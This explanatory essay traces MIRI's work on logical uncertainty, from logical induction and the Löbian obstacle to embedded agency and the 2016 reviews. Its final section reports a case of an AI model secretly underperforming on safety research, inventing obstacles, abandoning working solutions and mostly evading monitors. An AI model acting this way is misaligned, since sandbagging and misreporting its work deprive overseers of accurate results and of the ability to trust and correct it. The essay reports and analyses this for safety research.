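*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations between sentences. If a fast program lists triples of sentences, and PA can prove that exactly one sentence in each triple is true, an inductively coherent method gives the nth triple probabilities that add up to nearly 1 by its nth round of guesses, once n is large enough. It does so even if the proofs are too long to find by then. Two further conditions require that the probability of a contradiction goes to 0, and that probabilities converge along any quickly listed sequence in which each sentence implies the next. Together,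 the three conditions guarantee coherence in the limit. They also mean that if a fast program lists only theorems, the method eventually gives the listed sentences probabilities near 1 before it can check them.

Garrabrant and colleagues met these conditions with a version of Demski's lottery that draws programs instead of single sentences and looks for fairly short proofs that their output is contradictory. They had no reason to think this method would assign a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being a 7.

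The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, dealt with frequencies. It considers a forecaster that sees the results of small computations and predicts those of large ones, but may wait arbitrarily long to learn whether it was right. Such delays make a good forecaster hard to recognize. Suppose one digit of pi decides whether ten sentences are true, another decides a hundred, and another a thousand. If the digits are unpredictable and each outcome is equally likely, 50% is the right forecast every time. But if the thousand sentences all turn out to be true, a forecaster who said 50% for each looks terrible. The paper's solution is to judge forecasters on predictions spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next prediction.

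### Logical induction

In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues obtained both properties from a single condition in *Logical Induction*. The condition weakens a requirement from an old argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together are sure to lose them money. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, will spend $1.20 to get back $1. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets to argue that probabilities should obey the usual rules.

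The argument sets too high a standard for a limited reasoner, because anyone who has calculated a digit of pi can win money from someone who hasn't. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains that the new condition only requires that no efficient bettor can win unlimited amounts without also risking unlimited amounts.

Garrabrant and colleagues set this up as a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A separate process publishes more theorems every day. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy and sell based on the prices so far, and its running time must be polynomial in the day number. A trader's holdings have a value in each assignment of true and false to the sentences that the published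 theorems haven't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed loss. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

For example, if the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would stop growing once the sentence was proved, and after that it would make 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit without learning whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, spending $5 in total. If a theorem then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

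This is why prices come to respect logical relations. If exactly one of three sentences is true and their prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each and make 10 cents. Prices also can't swing up and down forever, as they do under Demski's troll, because a trader could buy low and sell high each time.

The same reasoning applies to frequencies. Suppose 30% of the sentences in a sequence are true, no efficient trader can tell which, and their prices keep dropping to 25 cents. A trader that buys at those prices makes about 5 cents a share on average. To limit its losses, it never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled sentences at a time. Its profits would still grow without limit, so the prices must approach 30 cents. The Benford sentences are easy to list and all decidable, so if they look random to the traders in this way, their prices approach 0.30103.

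### Building the market

Such a market is hard to construct because prices depend on trades, which depend on prices. For example, a sentence might say that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy; otherwise, it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues required traders to adjust their orders continuously as prices change, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

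The construction first lists every efficient trader and scales down each one's trades so that it can't lose more than a fixed budget. It then adds them into one combined trader, giving less weight to those later in the list and to larger budgets. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. Each day, the algorithm searches for prices that limit the combined trader's gain to at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on. Its total gain never reaches $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

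Garrabrant and colleagues compared the result with their list of seventeen desirable properties. They had designed the algorithm to meet only the first and twelfth, and proved that the ten in between follow.

| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| Met (1–12) | Computable approximability, coherence in the limit, approximate coherence, learning frequencies, calibration, two forms of non-dogmatism, matching an ideal sequence predictor in the limit, approximate Bayesianism, knowledge of its own beliefs, trust in its future beliefs, resistance to efficient Dutch books |
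| Not met (13–15) | Gaifman inductivity, efficiency, directing effort to the questions that matter for a decision |
| Unclear (16–17) | Answering counterpossible questions, use of old evidence |

Some of the first twelve hold only in a weak sense. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because the definition concerns only long-run behavior. The length of the long run is also uncomputable. If a program could calculate a day by which every theorem's price must be near $1, it could then check later prices to determine which sentences are provable, which no program can do in general.

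The philosopher David Corfield, replying to Yuan, thought the paper explained little about what gives mathematicians good reason to believe a conjecture, which is often an analogy with something already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered that a logical inductor learns any analogy that an efficient program can turn into predictions about sentences. Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take this form.

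Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use and called its running time "abysmal". They compared it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. But the idea behind Solomonoff induction, combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones, is common in machine learning. They suggested trying something similar for logic, with a small set of fast traders in a limited domain and standard approximation methods to find the prices. In 2016 nobody had yet tested this approach.

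## Why would a theory of logical uncertainty help to align AI?

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend their algorithm for practical use, so its value for AI safety depends on whether understanding ideal reasoning helps people build real systems they can trust. Soares and Fallenstein argued in their 2014 overview of the agenda that it would. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they didn't think testing alone could show that a system meets this standard.

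One of their examples was a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. The algorithm was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The circuit it produced used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A more capable system would have many more such options, and its mistakes could be catastrophic.

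Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal explanation of why a system should keep working in situations where it hasn't been tested. This requires a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an account of why the actual program solves it. The account can't be written until the program exists, but they thought researchers could start on the problem statement immediately.

MIRI researchers used the history of computer chess to explain the value of a theory of logical uncertainty. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game, then work backward from the final positions to find the best move.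 No computer can list every line of play, but anyone who understands the method can say what a practical chess program is approximating. A theory of logical uncertainty would similarly let people say what systems are approximating when they reason about consequences they can't fully compute.

Soares and Fallenstein expected AI to take over much of computer science, so they chose topics they considered unsafe to delegate. An AI that is good at engineering could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor. But someone who delegates the study of good reasoning needs to know what to ask for. Probability theory lets a person ask a machine for better approximations of Bayesian inference. Without it, they could only ask for good ways to revise one's confidence, and would have no standard for judging the answer.

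### Trusting a smarter successor

The agenda applies logical uncertainty most directly to systems that improve themselves. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a system that creates or becomes a superintelligence, rather than build a superintelligence directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system judges its successors. It can read a successor's code, so its uncertainty about what that code will do in a given situation is logical. It can't remove this uncertainty by computing every action in advance, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. It therefore needs Vingean reflection, which means finding reasons to trust a successor without predicting each action.

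Engineers often use formal proof for software that must not fail, such as autopilots, so Soares and Fallenstein began with agents that demand proofs. Suppose a parent and its successor both reason in PA, and the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever PA proves is true.
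3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can't in general prove the second step, which is "if PA proves P, then P". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if PA proves this statement, PA also proves P itself. So if P is "this action is safe", the parent can prove that the successor's proof of P would be reliable only if PA already proves P without that assurance. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the parent from giving the successor general approval. If the parent could prove the second step for every sentence, PA would prove everything, including that 0 = 1.

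One partial solution is to give the parent a stronger theory, such as PA plus an axiom that PA's proofs are reliable. The parent can then approve a successor that uses PA, but each successor must use a weaker theory than its parent. Starting with more such axioms allows a chain of any chosen finite length.

Trusting successors without a reason leads to the opposite problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it leaves the job to the next day's self, which it trusts to get the button pressed, so it never presses the button.

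### What a logical inductor can trust

A logical inductor can gain confidence in a theory without proving that the theory is reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, the inductor becomes increasingly confident on day n that no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from PA, with its probability approaching 1 as n grows. This holds for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the inductor never becomes certain that PA is free of contradictions at every proof length.

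A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future beliefs. If it expects tomorrow's price for a sentence to be 80 cents or 40 cents with equal probability, today's price should be about 60 cents. A stronger result is, roughly, that its present probability for φ, given that its future probability for φ will be above some number p, is at least about p.

This trust needs an exception for self-reference. Let φ be "my probability for φ next week will be below 0.5". If that probability turns out to be above 0.5, φ is false, so the inductor shouldn't defer to it. The theorem avoids a contradiction by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. The inductor learns that next week's probability will be almost exactly 0.5, and the gradual threshold gives almost no weight to probabilities barely above 0.5.

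These results get around part of the Löbian obstacle, but they concern a reasoner that runs the same algorithm for longer, not a successor with a different design. A logical inductor also has no goals and takes no actions, and a successor could have accurate beliefs but use them for the wrong purpose. Three years after *Logical Induction*, Demski and Garrabrant still listed Vingean reflection as an open problem. Existing results on agents that trust their successors applied only to limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for an outcome above an acceptable threshold.

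### Choosing among impossible actions

Decision theory needs an account of logical uncertainty for a different reason. A deterministic agent in a given situation will take exactly one action, and its code makes every other action logically impossible. To choose well, the agent still has to consider the counterpossible question of what would happen if it took one of the others.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the difficulty with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself.

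| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 each | agent 0, copy 3 |
| Agent defects | agent 3, copy 0 | 1 each |

Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other. Defecting then earns one more point than cooperating whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1. But identical programs in identical situations make the same move, so either both cooperate and get 2 or both defect and get 1, and cooperating is better. A good theory would account for this logical link. It would also have to handle a copy written in another programming language, or one that makes the same move only 98% of the time. Such cases matter outside puzzles because people and machines often base their actions on predictions of what others will do.

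Letting an agent prove things about itself can make matters worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of how much each choice yields. If the proof shows that $5 is the better choice, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's theory can prove this. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the smaller amount.

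Logical induction doesn't yet solve this problem. A logical inductor can estimate the probability of an outcome, given an action, by dividing the price of "the action and the outcome" by the price of the action. Garrabrant and colleagues saw intuitive reasons to expect sensible estimates while the inductor is still unsure what the agent will do, but they had no guarantee. Once the price of an action reaches zero, the division gives 0/0, and their definition sets the conditional probability of every outcome to 1, so getting $10 and getting nothing both become certain.

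Making the agent occasionally act at random keeps the probability of each action above zero and lets the agent see what each action leads to. But taking an action unpredictably can have different results from taking it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant who was disposed to steal, but couldn't foresee a single random theft, so that theft might go unpunished.

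### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* reorganized the agenda around the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Unlike a video-game player, who is outside the game and could in principle model all of it, an embedded agent is smaller than its world, may meet copies of itself, and is made of parts it can change. Demski and Garrabrant divided the resulting problems into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (building trustworthy successors) and subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's parts from working against it).

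"Embedded Agency" treats logical uncertainty as part of the problem of embedded world-models. An agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, yet be able to work out only a few of the consequences. The paper compares probability to a scale on which possible worlds are weights, and each observation removes some of them. It compares logic to a tree that grows from axioms and never stops growing. A limited reasoner has to assign probabilities to possible worlds before it has worked out all the logical consequences, so Demski's troll can manipulate those probabilities by choosing which proofs to show it.

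Logical uncertainty affects empirical reasoning as well as mathematics. Suppose someone has two possible blueprints for a Rube Goldberg machine and sees the ball leave by the top chute. Normally they would favor the blueprint that made this more likely. But if they can't work out where the ball would go under either blueprint, they don't know which one the observation supports.

It also causes trouble for updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory's appeal with a card game. Alice gets a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high,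 and she loses $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents each time, so an updateless agent keeps even a low card hidden.

The theory assumes that the earlier self can foresee every situation, but a limited agent learns of possibilities it had never considered. Planning a response to every possible observation is also harder than choosing an action after seeing one. With two actions and ten possible observations, the earlier, less informed self has to compare 2^10 = 1,024 plans.

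Without a theory of logical uncertainty, it is also hard to explain how an agent could trust its future selves. Bayesian updating is the main known way to keep an agent's decisions consistent over time, but an embedded agent can't update this way because it can't start with every hypothesis and know all their consequences.

Demski and Garrabrant justified the research differently from the 2014 agenda. They presented embedded agency mainly as an intellectual puzzle and compared the work to science rather than engineering. They worried that developers would build powerful systems while relying on confused concepts of what an agent is. They did not expect future AI systems to fail because they were "bad at counterfactuals". This justification avoids a naive picture of how the theory would be used, but it also makes the safety claim harder to test, since it names no particular failure that the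 theory would prevent.

### The 2016 reviews

The Open Philanthropy Project had already examined the safety case while deciding on a grant to MIRI. It asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to review recent MIRI papers. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) assess *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, the two papers that preceded logical induction. The third paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, built a finite tower of trust into a theorem-proving program.

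An outside reviewer called the Fallenstein and Kumar paper "an important milestone" toward analyzing systems that have some understanding of themselves, but noted that nobody had yet applied it to self-updating software. Two internal advisers doubted that the underlying problem would arise. One expected AI systems to rely on heuristics and to use logic only when it helped. The other thought that a system could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, but added that nobody who had seriously engaged with MIRI's argument would consider the matter settled.

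The other two papers were criticized for proving results only about the long run. An adviser pointed out that a system could miss many patterns and still be safe, provided it was appropriately uncertain. A system that satisfied the condition in *Inductive Coherence* could be dangerous if it had to act after a limited time, because the condition allows it to be certain of an unproved claim as long as it later corrects itself. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good situations are. A reviewer of the paper on delays found it almost "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a problem that arises from a lack of it.

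Another adviser did think that a theory of logical uncertainty could help a learning system estimate its own uncertainty. If the system considers a large enough family of models, one of them may be accurate, and the remaining errors would then come largely from limited computation, which the theory would address. But the adviser doubted that researchers could be sure of having an accurate model, and preferred systems that would be robust without one.

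In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that the systems MIRI had in mind needn't resemble theorem provers any more than humans do, and that MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He agreed that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about real AI systems. But he argued that heuristics still needed theory, since a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it would be to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

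Soares's reply largely answers the theorem-prover objection, but the objection about the long run is harder to answer. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was especially compelling on its own, and said they were valuable because they led to logical induction. But the long-run objection applies to logical induction too. Shannon's tree determines the best move in every chess position, whereas the logical induction criterion allows any probability on any particular day. The criterion is therefore a much weaker standard for judging a system that has to act by a deadline.

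### Ability without the theory

AI models now help to prove major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis. They must be able to judge which approaches look promising before they have a proof, which is a practical skill in handling logical uncertainty. They learned this skill through training, without a satisfactory theory of what their probabilities should be. This fits what one of the 2016 advisers expected, that people would train systems to reason well and then have to check their reliability by experiment.

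Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty so that people would have grounds for trusting an AI system. They wrote in 2014 that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce superintelligence, but that people would probably be unable to align the result. AI's success at mathematics doesn't refute that argument, because MIRI never said in its agenda that AI would need the theory to become capable.

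People can sometimes trust a result without understanding the reasoning that produced it. Mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because independent programs checked it, not because they have a theory of how Claude reasons. But this works only when people can state exactly what counts as success. No comparable program can check whether a plan for an economy or a new AI system will have good consequences.

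More recent evidence supports the claim about delegation. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI called it capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

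This supports Soares and Fallenstein's warning that people can't safely delegate research to a system that may deceive them. It gives less support to their choice of topics. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and thought that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. A theory of logical uncertainty wouldn't obviously have prevented the problem, but better monitoring or training might have.

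The risk also differs between parts of the research. A model that secretly underperformed could fail to produce a proof about logical uncertainty, but it would struggle to get a false one past a proof checker. Choosing what to prove is harder to delegate. Lean could verify that an algorithm satisfies the logical induction criterion, but people would still have to judge whether a system that meets this criterion reasons well enough to be trusted with a decision.
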